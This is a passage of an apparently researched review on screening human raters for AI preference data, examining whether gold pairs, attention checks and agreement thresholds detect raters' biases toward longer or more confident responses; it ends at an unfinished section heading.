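As with rater bias, ordinary marks show which markers are more severe than others, but not whether the whole team is too severe. Seeded scripts with agreed marks can be used to measure the team's overall severity.

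The model has no term for essay length. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether seeding catches markers who favour long essays, but the example below shows what such a test would need. Two markers judge four seeds, and the board accepts any mark within 4 of the agreed mark.

| Seed | Agreed mark | Severe marker | Marker who favours length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short essay | 20 | 17 | 17 |
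| Short essay | 30 | 27 | 27 |
| Long essay | 20 | 17 | 23 |
| Long essay | 30 | 27 | 33 |
| Average difference from agreed mark | | −3 | 0 |

Both markers pass on every seed. The average difference identifies the severe marker, but it is zero for the other one. That marker would give 28 to a long essay worth 25 and 27 to a short essay worth 30, putting them in the wrong order, while the severe marker would keep them in the right order. To find the length bias, the board has to compare the differences for long essays (+3) with those for short ones (−3), so it needs to have recorded the length of each seed.

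It also needs long and short seeds with the same agreed mark, which may be hard to find among real essays. In 2005, Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared the lengths and marks of sample essays from the SAT, the American college admissions test. As Michael Winerip reported in *SAT Essay Test Rewards Length and Ignores Errors*, Perelman concluded that marking the samples by length alone would be right over 90% of the time. That doesn't prove the markers were biased, because better writers may write more in 25 minutes. But a marker who favours length would give the agreed mark to most seeds like these.

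If the board used only the short essay worth 20 and the long essay worth 30 from the table, the marker who favours length would give them 17 and 33. A supervisor would probably conclude that the marker exaggerates the difference between weak and strong work. The usual advice would be to give less extreme marks, which would not address the preference for length.

Agreed marks can also share the markers' bias, as gold answers can. If the senior examiners favour long answers, the board's feedback would teach an unbiased marker to favour them too.

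## Records of preference-data collection: which checks are used and what they report

Research teams that collect preference data usually set the agreed answers themselves. They label some of the comparisons and keep the raters whose choices match theirs often enough. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, describes this as one of two standard criteria for screening raters, along with agreement among the raters.

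### Screening by agreement with researchers

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues gave the labelling company Scale AI about 100 example comparisons of their own. They noted that many comparisons have no clear right answer, especially when the two outputs are similar, and that low agreement made quality control harder.

A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) described a fuller procedure for raters who compared summaries. During paid training, new raters learned immediately after some comparisons which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept raters who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough, but didn't report the thresholds. Later, 10% to 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers compare raters with each other.

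On one set of summaries, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. A rater who matches the researchers on three out of four comparisons may be as good a judge as they are. The researchers' agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed comparisons. Discussion can correct oversights, but it probably doesn't correct a preference that the whole team shares.

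Stiennon and colleagues also watched for drift in raters' preferences. Most batches included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from one fixed model, and the rate at which raters preferred each kind stayed roughly constant. The same method could show whether a pool's preference for length is growing, but not whether it was too strong to begin with.

OpenAI screened applicants in a similar way for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022). Applicants ranked outputs and flagged sensitive text, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels. The cutoff was about 75% agreement on each task. Applicants also wrote responses to sensitive prompts and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they could recognise sensitive speech. The cutoffs were "soft",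 and the final choice was subjective.

The InstructGPT project also changed its instructions to raters, who put helpfulness above truthfulness when labelling training data but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater who chose a helpful but partly inaccurate response could be following the instructions in the first phase and breaking them in the second, so any gold pair that depended on this trade-off would have needed a new answer.

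Meta used stricter entry tests for its Llama 2 models, as *Llama 2* (2023) describes. Applicants had to match the team's criteria on 80% of the answers in a 42-question test that included writing. In another test, on grading and ranking responses, they had to agree with the team on at least 27 of 31 questions.

*Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023) describes a shorter test of ten comparisons. The researchers picked comparisons on which four annotators had all agreed, and left out any that were too easy. Applicants needed more than 85% agreement with in-house annotators and had to explain their choices in writing. Only 29 of 1,000 applicants passed.

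For Anthropic's 2022 data on helpfulness and harmlessness, Bai, Jones and colleagues chose to spot-check workers' writing rather than filter workers by agreement (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). They guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the chatbot would also judge responses well. They concentrated on the roughly 20 workers who had produced about 80% of the data at that stage, and banned a small number of people for very poor work.

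When Bai and colleagues later compared workers' choices with their own, average agreement was only about 63%. They also noticed that workers often preferred responses containing dead web links, which can make a response look better supported than it is. A gold pair with a dead link in the worse response would have tested for this preference directly, which a check of the worker's writing could not do.

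### Why agreement can select for a shared bias

Screening by agreement removes people who click at random, but it can also favour applicants who share the researchers' biases. Suppose researchers with a length bias of 1 set a test of 30 comparisons with a pass mark of 26. Twenty comparisons are clear, with a quality gap of 4, and ten are close, with a gap of 0.5. The longer response is better in half of each group.

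The researchers discuss each comparison and mark the response that looks better to them. They get all the clear comparisons right. In the ten close ones, their bias toward longer responses outweighs the quality gap, so they mark the longer response as better every time and are wrong five times.

| Applicant | Agreement on clear comparisons | Agreement on close comparisons | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
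| Unbiased | 98% | 50% | 30% |
| Length bias of 1 | 97% | 72% | 78% |

If half the applicants are unbiased and half share the researchers' bias, the average bias rises from 0.5 among all applicants to 0.72 among those who pass. The close comparisons cause nearly all of this increase. If all 30 comparisons were clear, over 99% of both groups would pass, but the test would be a poor measure of how well applicants judge ordinary work.

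Choosing test items by unanimous agreement can make the problem worse. Suppose four annotators with a length bias of 1.5 judge many pairs with a quality gap of 1, and the longer response is better in half of them. When all four agree, they choose the longer response 98% of the time, compared with 50% for four unbiased annotators. The ten-comparison test had no random text and no obvious answers, so unanimous agreement on its items could reflect shared taste as well as quality.

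*Safe RLHF* (2023) describes a project in which the research team checked batches of work against an agreement threshold. It explains that full agreement would be unrealistic and too expensive, and that aiming for it could add the team's own biases. A lower threshold reduces this risk, although raters who share the team's biases still pass more easily.

Low agreement can also result from flaws in the researchers' criteria. *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset labelled by 70 full-time crowdworkers, required at least 90% agreement on inspected batches. Early on, researchers and workers disagreed about whether a response had to be correct to count as harmless, and about how a chatbot should discuss topics such as gun control. The researchers concluded that their criteria were too simple, and agreement rose by about 15% after they changed them. If they had dismissed the workers who disagreed,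 they would have kept those who happened to share their unstated assumptions.

Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out labels from low-agreement raters did not improve the reward model, and that most attempts to filter the data made it less accurate. However, they selected reward models using labels from the same pool of raters, so this finding doesn't show whether filtering would affect a bias that the pool shares.

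### Checks in recent datasets

Meta's Community Alignment dataset has one of the most detailed public accounts of quality checks. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes 233,319 comparisons collected in 2025 from 3,603 people in five countries. Annotators chose the best of four responses and had to complete ten training tasks before they started.

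In the training phase, 9.4% of tasks were attention tests in which only one response was relevant. For example, a prompt might ask for an essay for a science project, and the three irrelevant responses might be a recipe, a joke and text about booking a cruise. The team removed anyone who failed two or more of these tests. Annotators worked in groups of 500, and a group could start the main work only after passing at least 85% of its attention tests. Researchers at Cohere had already used off-topic distractors in a 2023 study.

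An annotator who did only the required ten tasks would have seen about one attention test on average, so many careless annotators may never have had a chance to fail twice. The written explanations were probably a stronger check. In training, annotators had to justify every choice, and each group needed auditors to rate at least 85% of its sampled explanations as medium or high quality. In the main phase, annotators justified 28% of their choices. The team removed people who repeatedly gave poor explanations, copied and pasted them, or seemed to be using AI to write them.

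Altogether, the team removed more than 350 annotators who had failed multiple checks. It doesn't break this figure down by type of check, so we can't tell how many of them failed the attention tests.

None of these checks would remove a careful person who likes long responses and can write a good explanation, such as "this one covers more of what I asked". Removing them wouldn't have made sense either, because the instructions told annotators to rely solely on their own opinions. A developer who wants a concise chatbot would have to correct for the preference for length later.

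Auditors graded how well raters explained their choices, but a researcher could also count how often raters mention detail or thoroughness and compare this with the lengths of the responses they chose.

In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) checked their raters in more depth. They needed reliable human ratings to compare with those of AI judges, to test whether the judges favour their own responses. Three trained in-house annotators rated each of 5,364 responses on six qualities, including helpfulness and conciseness, rather than stating a preference between two responses.

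For attention checks, the researchers altered responses so that they deserved a low score on a particular quality. These are harder to spot than off-topic responses because the annotator has to notice the right fault. The researchers removed anyone who repeatedly failed the checks and had other annotators redo the work.

A separate team with more expertise rated a random 210 of the responses. The ordinary annotators matched these gold ratings 91% of the time on average, and at least 84% of the time on every quality. Choosing gold items at random avoids the usual tendency to pick easy ones. But most responses in this dataset were good, so someone who gave high scores to everything might also have matched many of the gold ratings. Spiliopoulou and colleagues report that all three annotators agreed 81% of the time, but that Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.28, on a scale where 0 means agreement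 no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They attribute such differences between raw agreement and alpha to very uneven scores.

Agreement between people and AI judges can also hide a shared bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that AI judges gave longer responses higher scores, but this link practically disappeared once the researchers accounted for the human ratings. The longer responses may have been better, or people and AI judges may have been biased toward length in the same way. The researchers acknowledge that their statistical model assumes the latter.

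Some recent projects rely on agreement between raters. For the test set in Jin, Yuan and colleagues' *Omni-Reward* (2025), three doctoral students judged pairs of texts, images, videos and other outputs, each with a written criterion for choosing between them. The team discarded 23% of the items because the criterion was invalid, then 15% because the students' preferences conflicted. Discarding conflicts removes many close pairs but keeps pairs on which all three students made the same mistake. The written criteria are more promising for control items, since a criterion such as "prefer the briefer answer" would turn a matched pair into a gold pair.

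Most raters can pass an entry test and still agree poorly when they label. In *MetaHarm* (2025), which collected labels for harmful videos rather than preferences, 94% of crowdworkers passed five filter questions, but Krippendorff's alpha among those who went on to label the videos was only 0.21.

The table compares the checks in the main preference and rating projects. "No figure" means that the description of the check doesn't give one.

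| Source | Control item or other check | Share of tasks | Pass mark | Removals | Check tied to length, tone or format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers' choices | 10–20% from a shared pool | No figure | Lowest performers; no figure | None described |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Researchers' rankings and flags | Entry test | About 75% | No figure | None described |
| Bai and colleagues | Spot checks of writing | No figure | None | A small number | None described |
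| *Llama 2* | Team's answers and preferences | Entry tests | 80%, then 27 of 31 | No figure | None described |
| *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* | Ten unanimous comparisons | Entry test | Over 85% | 971 of 1,000 applicants not chosen | None described |
| Zhang, Milli and colleagues | Only one relevant response | 9.4% in training | Fewer than two failures | Over 350, all checks combined | None described |
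| Spiliopoulou and colleagues | Altered responses; expert ratings | No figure for altered responses; 4% with expert ratings | No repeated failures | No figure | Conciseness rated, but no separate test of length bias |
| Jin, Yuan and colleagues | Agreement among three raters | All | No conflict | Items, not raters | None described |

No project in the table describes a gold pair designed to test for a preference for length, a confident tone or formatting. Some addressed length in their instructions. In the final InstructGPT evaluations, for example, raters were told that a helpful response should not be overly long or repeat the question. But no project describes checking whether individual raters followed that advice.

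### Labels from ordinary users

Companies also collect preferences from their users, for example when ChatGPT shows someone two responses and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that gold questions don't work here because users write their own prompts. They propose generating one response with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model's response more often, while careless users should choose each about equally.

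In their model, a user's attentiveness η runs from 0 (choosing at random) to 1 (choosing carefully), and μ is how often people who judge carefully prefer the stronger model:

chance of picking the stronger model = ½ + η × (μ − ½)

If a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 65% of the time (μ), a user with an attentiveness η of 0.5 picks it 57.5% of the time. The method estimates each user's η from their past choices and keeps the labels of attentive users.

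The formula does not account for bias. If the stronger model gives the longer response 80% of the time, a user who always picks the longer response will pick the stronger model 80% of the time and appear fully attentive. If that model gives the shorter response 80% of the time, the same user will appear careless. Developers who use this method should therefore choose two models that write responses of similar length.

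### No separate group of bad raters

Most of these checks sort raters into those who pass and those who fail, which works best if unreliable raters form a distinct group. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such a group in existing data and found none.

In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. One analysis divided the variation in each rater's ratings within a theme, such as financial harm, by the variation in random sets of that rater's own ratings. A ratio near 1 means the rater treats prompts on the same theme no more consistently than prompts chosen at random. Most raters scored below 1, and the scores varied continuously, with no gap between good and bad raters. Demographic and psychological traits explained very little of the variation.

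The sample is small, and the original collectors' checks may already have removed some careless raters. Still, Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, one person scored the same chatbot reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

When raters vary continuously, a pass mark separates people who are almost the same. Suppose an organiser repeats 20 items and requires at least 16 matching answers, or 80%. A rater whose long-run match rate is 78% would still pass 54% of the time, and one whose rate is 82% would fail 28% of the time.

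Excluding inconsistent raters can also change the pool's average opinion. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half. Filtering out the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't prove that the stricter raters were right, and Ghafouri and colleagues say the effect of such filtering on reward models is still an open question.

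Ghafouri and colleagues suggest keeping all raters but giving inconsistent ones less weight, as a softer alternative to excluding them. This avoids an arbitrary cutoff but doesn't address consistent bias. They point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can look highly reliable even if the researchers meant something else. Raters with a length bias also look consistent, so weighting by consistency could increase the influence of that bias.

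## Experiments with control items inside preference tasks

Control items are useful for screening only if the raters who pass them also judge the other comparisons better. Liu and colleagues tested this in 2025 by comparing gold pairs with instructed checks. Their principal–agent model had led them to recommend golden questions with very certain answers, and their experiment tests for carelessness. A 2023 study used off-topic distractors and found that raters miss more errors in confident responses, a bias that the distractors were not designed to detect.

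### Gold pairs against instructed checks

Liu and colleagues recruited 90 people through Prolific. Each person read pairs of chatbot responses to dubious requests, such as how to avoid paying for copyrighted material, and chose the safer one. "Safer" meant less likely to harm or offend society. The pairs came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of safety comparisons. Everyone earned £1, and those who answered the golden questions correctly earned another £0.50. The task description warned raters that the attention check looked similar to the other questions.

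Each rater judged two gold pairs among the ordinary ones. Half of the raters saw the gold pairs unchanged, and the other half saw the same pairs with an instruction added to the prompt, such as "please select Response 2 to get the bonus". This design is sensible because only the instruction differed between the two groups.

The table shows how often raters chose the response that the dataset labels as better on the ordinary questions.

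| Golden questions | Raters who got both right | Raters who got at least one wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold pairs (45 raters) | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed checks (45 raters) | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that gold pairs identify good raters better, but they report no significance test. They describe seven ordinary questions per rater, but their published list contains six. Depending on which is right, the two averages for gold pairs imply that 15, 30 or 34 of the 45 raters failed.

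In all three cases, the 11-point difference has a standard error of 4 to 5 points if the answers are independent. Raters who fail gold pairs are therefore probably less accurate elsewhere. But the advantage of gold pairs over instructed checks is 4.1 points, with a standard error of at least 5, so it could easily be due to chance.

One of the instructed checks may also have made this type of check look less useful than it is. In the published version, it tells raters to select a response that explains how to hurt a former partner on social media, although their task was to choose the safer response. A careful rater who put the task first would fail the check, and a few such raters would raise the average accuracy of those who failed.

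The raters who failed the gold pairs were 81% accurate on the ordinary questions. Random clicking would have given about 50%, so most of them were not clicking at random and more likely had occasional lapses. A rater who guesses on a third of the questions and gets the rest right is 83% accurate and passes both gold pairs 69% of the time, so with only two golden questions, many raters end up in the wrong group. Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens of golden questions, or up to a hundred, in practice.

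The comparison also doesn't show that gold pairs make people work harder, because raters who pass may have been more careful from the start. To measure an effect on effort, the researchers would have to compare the average accuracy of all 45 raters in one half with that of all 45 in the other.

### Selecting gold pairs by a reward model's confidence

Writing gold pairs by hand is slow, so Liu and colleagues propose an algorithm that finds them in the data waiting for labels. A reward model scores both responses in every pair, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference in scores into a probability *p* that the first response is better. The algorithm then calculates the model's certainty:

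certainty = 2 × |*p* − ½|

Certainty is 0 when the model gives both responses the same score and approaches 1 as the score difference grows. A difference of 0.5 gives a certainty of 0.24, and a difference of 3 gives 0.91. The algorithm ranks all the pairs by certainty, takes as many from the top as the organiser wants, and uses the higher-scoring response in each pair as the gold answer.

To see whether people agree with these answers, Liu and colleagues ran an open reward model from the Skywork series on six preference datasets. On most of them, the model agreed with the existing labels more than 90% of the time for the tenth of pairs it was most certain about, and less often for the rest. Two other reward models gave similar results.

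This agreement is good evidence that the selected pairs are clear, but the reward model and the human labellers may share a bias. In UltraFeedback, one of the six datasets, GPT-4 provided the labels, so agreement there shows only that two AI systems prefer the same responses.

A biased reward model can also produce a lopsided set of gold pairs even when every gold answer is correct. Suppose the longer response is better in half of all pairs, and its quality advantage follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. If the reward model adds a bonus of 1 for length, the longer response is the gold answer in about 90% of the tenth of pairs where the model's scores differ most. These answers are all correct because the bonus is too small to reverse a large difference in quality. But with so few incongruent pairs, raters who prefer long responses would have an advantage in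 total scores.

Liu and colleagues suggest that human experts could filter the candidates after the reward model has selected them. Experts could remove wrong or doubtful answers, but in the example they would find nothing wrong with any individual pair, and they couldn't restore the incongruent pairs that the algorithm had not selected. They would also have to check the balance of the whole set.

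Experts may also be less reliable judges of preferences than this suggestion assumes. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues write that expert monitoring "performs poorly in preference annotation", partly because annotators differ from one another. That criticism concerns monitoring ordinary work, where many comparisons are close, so it matters less for pairs that nearly everyone finds easy.

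A simple change to the algorithm would help more. The organiser could split the pairs into two lists, according to whether the reward model scores the longer or the shorter response higher, then rank each list and take the same number of pairs from the top of each. A constant length bonus shifts every score difference in a list by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the order. In the example above, this would give equal numbers of congruent and incongruent pairs with similar quality gaps. Real data are less symmetrical, so the organiser would still need to check that the two kinds are about equally hard.

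### What the 2025 experiment could detect

For the experiment, Liu and colleagues used the two pairs for which the Skywork model's predictions were most confident. A second reward model, trained on the same dataset, gave the better response in each pair a probability of over 99.99%. If an unbiased rater chose that response with the same probability, the quality gap would be 9.2. A rater with a length bias of 1 would then fail an incongruent pair only about once in 3,700 attempts.

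Neither gold pair is likely to reveal a preference for length. The safer response has 72 words against the other's 75 in the pair about harvesting endangered species, and 86 against 73 in the pair about a former partner. A rater who always picked the longer response would fail the first and pass the second, but two pairs provide almost no evidence about a moderate bias.

The ordinary questions are not a neutral standard either. Liu and colleagues kept only pairs where a reward model gave the response preferred by human annotators a probability above 90%. Accuracy in this experiment therefore means agreeing with both the annotators and the reward model, which may share a bias.

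The filter also removed most of the close comparisons, where a moderate bias has the largest effect. Liu and colleagues use such comparisons from another dataset, HelpSteer, as examples of poor golden questions. In one, two responses describe the history of the bed, one in about 150 words and the other in about 250, and neither is clearly better. A rater with a length bias would tend to choose the longer response, but no one could fairly mark that choice as wrong.

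Liu and colleagues don't report accuracy by length or tone, but the data might allow a rough test for length bias. The safer response appears to be shorter in three of the six ordinary questions on the published list and longer in the other three. If raters did much worse when the safer response was shorter, that would suggest a bias toward longer responses. The comparison would need no new raters, but six pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, because one unusually hard pair could create the same pattern.

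### Distractors and confident errors

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides some of the best evidence that attentive people can be biased. The study used responses from models such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2. These models are now very old, so their error rates don't describe current chatbots, but the way people judged their responses may still be relevant.

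In the first of two experiments, Prolific workers saw pairs of responses to requests for a news summary, a product description or practical advice. One group checked each response for ten types of error, including factual mistakes, and a different group rated its quality from 1 to 5. Each of the 900 responses got four annotations.

As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues replaced some responses with distractors, which the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored the distractor lower than the other response in the pair over 97% of the time. If a careless rater does so half the time by chance, at most about 6% of these judgments were careless.

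Raters also made a mistake when marking errors in the distractors. The instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request, so a correct recipe should count as factually correct even if someone had asked for a news summary. But raters marked the distractors as having more factual errors and more internal contradictions than ordinary responses. They didn't mark them down for repetition or for refusing to answer, so they weren't just marking every type of error.

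Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a first impression of a response and let it influence their other judgments. Nearly all raters passed the distractor check, but their answers to more detailed questions about the same items showed a bias. Recording only whether each rater passed would not have revealed it.

The second experiment tested how a confident tone affects ratings. Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to answer assertively, cautiously, in simple language or in complex language, and also collected responses with no hidden instruction. Crowdworkers again marked errors and scored quality, this time for 1,500 responses.

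Changing a response's tone can also change how many errors it contains, so Hosking and colleagues annotated 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table excludes refusals, which became much more common when the instruction was to be cautious.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Conflicts with the request, crowdworkers | Conflicts with the request, researchers |
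|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The researchers found more factual errors in assertive responses than in cautious ones, while the crowdworkers marked fewer. The crowdworkers marked more than half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious responses, but less than a tenth as many in assertive ones.

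The samples are small. The percentages fit about 50 to 60 examples per instruction, so the 24.6% represents roughly 14 responses. The crowdworkers' shortfall is 17 points larger for assertive responses than for cautious ones, with a standard error of about 8 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. Hosking and colleagues also acknowledge that their own annotations are not strictly unbiased, and they could hardly have avoided noticing the tone of each response.

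The way the experiments combined annotations may have exaggerated the effect. The first experiment used the most common answer among a response's four annotations and counted a tie as half an error. The second experiment had a similar setup. If each rater notices an error 60% of the time, this method gives an average detection rate of 65%. If each rater notices it 30% of the time, the rate falls to 22%. A 30-point difference in individual detection rates becomes a 43-point difference in the combined labels.

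### Bias or limited effort?

The experiment doesn't show why raters missed errors in assertive responses. They may have sincerely found confident claims more believable, or used tone as a shortcut. The instructions asked them to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, which takes time. They earned £0.60 per pair, and the median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour. At that rate, they would have less than three minutes to check both responses for every type of error.

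A rater in a hurry can notice that a response is off topic without checking any of its facts. The distractors therefore can't show whether raters sincerely trust a confident tone or are reluctant to look things up. A better test would be a gold pair in which the worse response confidently states a known factual error. If raters caught more of these errors when they had extra time or a bonus for accuracy, limited effort would be part of the explanation. If extra effort made no difference, a sincere bias would be more likely.

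Another group of crowdworkers rated how assertive each response was, and their ratings correlated with the quality scores at 0.68. This suggests that a chatbot trained on such scores could become more assertive, but it doesn't prove that raters reward assertiveness for its own sake. Better responses may sound more confident because they are more complete, or people may rate a response as assertive because they already think it is good.

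Quality scores also rose with length until repetition became a problem. Hosking and colleagues didn't vary length separately from content, so this could be a bias toward longer answers, a reasonable preference for more complete ones, or both.

The results show that a pool of mostly attentive people can still trust confident responses too much, but they don't show whether the individuals who did best on distractors were any less biased. The 97% figure comes from the first experiment and the assertiveness result from the second. Hosking and colleagues also stopped people from doing more than one type of annotation, so the workers who marked errors were not the ones who scored quality.

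### No study has tested both in the same raters

No published study appears to have measured both control-item scores and bias toward length or confidence in the same raters. Such a study would need many raters if its control items were easy. On easy gold pairs with a quality gap of 4, half of them congruent, raters with a length bias of 1 score less than one percentage point below unbiased raters. If each rater answered ten of these pairs, the study would need about 420 biased and 420 unbiased raters to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller study would probably find no relationship between control scores and bias, even if harder pairs would have shown one.

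Some related preference studies measure bias but rely on written explanations to keep raters careful. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Prolific workers judged responses altered for length, jargon, structure or flattery. They had to justify their judgments in detail and were told that careless submissions would not be accepted.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) raises doubts about what such explanations reveal. Fifty Prolific workers each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and explained some of their choices. Four times, the page showed each worker a response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. The workers failed to object to 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

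In one example, a worker chose a response that explained why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected response, which calls Lucifer a planet, and the worker praised it as "specific and accurate". Wu found that explanations written after unnoticed swaps were about as long as genuine ones and took about as much time to write.

A rater who chooses a response for its length could therefore sincerely give a different reason afterwards. But Wu used no gold pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether the people who missed the swaps were careless. It also didn't measure how much each person favoured length or confidence.

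Agreement is no better as a test for bias among AI raters. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) uses simulated ratings of requests written by language learners, with a length bias built into the AI raters. Checks of consistency and agreement missed the bias, but a regression detected it by showing that AI scores rose by 0.23 points relative to the average human score for every 9.5 extra words. Since the data are simulated, this shows only that the checks can miss a length bias. The regression would also miss any bias that the human raters shared, because it uses their average as the standard.

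Studies outside preference work come closer to what is needed. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI suggestions for emissions figures in company reports. The researchers knew the right figures, so they could separately count the wrong suggestions people accepted and the right suggestions people changed. This is similar to comparing results on congruent and incongruent pairs, since trust in AI helps when the suggestion is right and hurts when it is wrong.

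A week before the task, the same people had answered questions about their attitudes to AI. Those sceptical of AI found errors more reliably, while those who favoured automation relied too heavily on its suggestions. Requiring people to enter a correction whenever they rejected a suggestion led them to accept more wrong suggestions. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. These results support measuring the direction of people's errors and suggest that a bonus alone may not correct a bias.

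*CounterCount* (2026) shows how an entry test can catch both problems, although its task was counting things in images. Candidates saw ten images with known answers. Four showed the usual number of something, and six showed an unusual number. Candidates had to answer at least eight, with an accuracy of 87.5% or more. The stated aim was to exclude careless people, but someone who looked at every image and always reported the number they expected would also fail, because they could get at most four answers right.

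## Experiments that vary length or confidence apart from quality

In several experiments, researchers have measured bias by changing the length or tone of a response while trying to keep its quality the same. The materials show what a control item aimed at bias could look like, although nobody has compared control-item scores with bias in the same raters. Most of the experiments use one of four designs.

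| Design | What stays fixed | Right answer | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incongruent pair | Which response is better; the worse one is longer or more confident | The better response | Raters may fail through lack of knowledge instead of bias |
| Length reversal | The better response, first with a shorter rival and then with a longer one | The better response both times | Rewriting the rival may change its quality as well as its length |
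| Matched pair | The content of both responses | Neither; an even split over many votes | The change may affect quality, and random clicking also gives an even split |
| Padding and truncation | The information, when padding; the wording of the part that remains, when truncating | Neither response in a padded pair; the full response in a truncated pair | Always picking the longer response is right for every truncated pair |

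### Lawyers and longer answers

*JudgmentBench* has some of the best data on length from skilled raters. Its 51 lawyers, who had a median of 10 years' experience, compared answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting an email to a client. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers at three levels, prompted to be excellent, good or intermediate on six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance. In 1,530 comparisons, the lawyers chose the higher-level answer 66.9% of the time.

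The higher-level answer was nearly always longer, and excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. To separate length from level, the researchers made the lower-level answer longer in 300 further comparisons by 12 of the same lawyers. Each comparison paired an excellent answer from an earlier comparison with a new lower-level answer, which was longer than the excellent one by about as much as the old lower-level answer had been shorter. For example, if the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the old lower-level answer had 900, the new one would have about 2,100.

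| Excellent answer compared with | Comparisons | Excellent answer chosen when longer | Excellent answer chosen when shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate answer | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Good answer | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| Both combined | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The overall drop of 26.7 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 11 to 41 points, so the reversal clearly had an effect, but its size is uncertain.

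*JudgmentBench* uses a simple model to divide the original advantage into a part that goes with length, *L*, and a remainder, *Q*:

excellent answer chosen when longer = 50% + *Q* + *L*

excellent answer chosen when shorter = 50% + *Q* − *L*

The original advantage above chance was 20.3 points. *L* is half the drop, or 13.3 points, which leaves 7.0 points for *Q*. About 66% of the advantage is associated with length (confidence interval 44% to 94%).

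This calculation assumes that being longer helps an excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it. It also assumes that rewriting the rival changes only its length, which is doubtful. A longer lower-level answer may cover points that the original missed. If those points hurt the excellent answer by 5 percentage points, the share associated with length would be 53%. If the new rival instead rambled and so helped the excellent answer by 5 points, the share would be 78%.

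The formula for estimating rater bias from gold pairs gives a similar result. The two overall rates correspond to log-odds of 0.86 and −0.25, so the lawyers' average pull toward the longer answer is 0.56, and the quality gap they perceived is 0.30. A rater with that pull picks the longer of two otherwise equal answers 64% of the time.

*JudgmentBench* warns that this pull is not necessarily a bias, because it includes any value the extra length added. If that value was 0.3, the bias would be only 0.26.

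The built-in answers are also weaker than gold answers should be. An "excellent" answer is one that Claude was instructed to make excellent, and Claude may not always have followed the instruction well. The researchers had GPT-5.4 judge 100 pairs at each step of the scale. It preferred the excellent answer to the good one 69 times, and the good answer to the intermediate one 67 times. Some other ways of creating the levels produced up to 90% agreement, but the researchers chose a harder set so that the comparisons wouldn't be trivial. These counts may still overstate how sound the built-in answers are, since a judge biased toward longer answers would also have preferred the higher levels.

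These pairs are therefore better for estimating a pool's average than for judging one lawyer. Even if every built-in answer were right, you would need about 80 reversed pairs to have an 80% chance of flagging a lawyer with the average pull, at a 5% false alarm rate. That would take about two and a half hours at the lawyers' median speed.

Haste may explain part of the pull towards longer answers. The median comparison took 1.9 minutes, enough to read about 450 words at a typical speed. In half of the comparisons, one answer was longer than the other by about 600 words or more. Each answer appeared in two of a task's three comparisons, so the lawyers didn't have to read everything afresh, but many probably skimmed. *JudgmentBench* suggests that they may have saved time with shortcuts such as favouring longer answers.

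How much longer an answer was seems to have mattered less than whether it was longer. In the original comparisons, the lawyers chose the higher-level answer 64% of the time when the lengths differed least (by up to 337 words) and 66% when they differed most (by more than 960). This fits a model that treats length as a 0-or-1 feature better than one in which the bias keeps growing with the ratio of the lengths.

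On other tasks, the lawyers scored answers one at a time against a checklist that legal experts had written. The higher-level answer scored higher only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The symmetric model predicts a similar figure, 57.0%, for comparisons between answers of equal length. Much of the apparent advantage of comparisons over checklists may therefore come from length, though the two figures come from different samples.

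### Padding that people dislike

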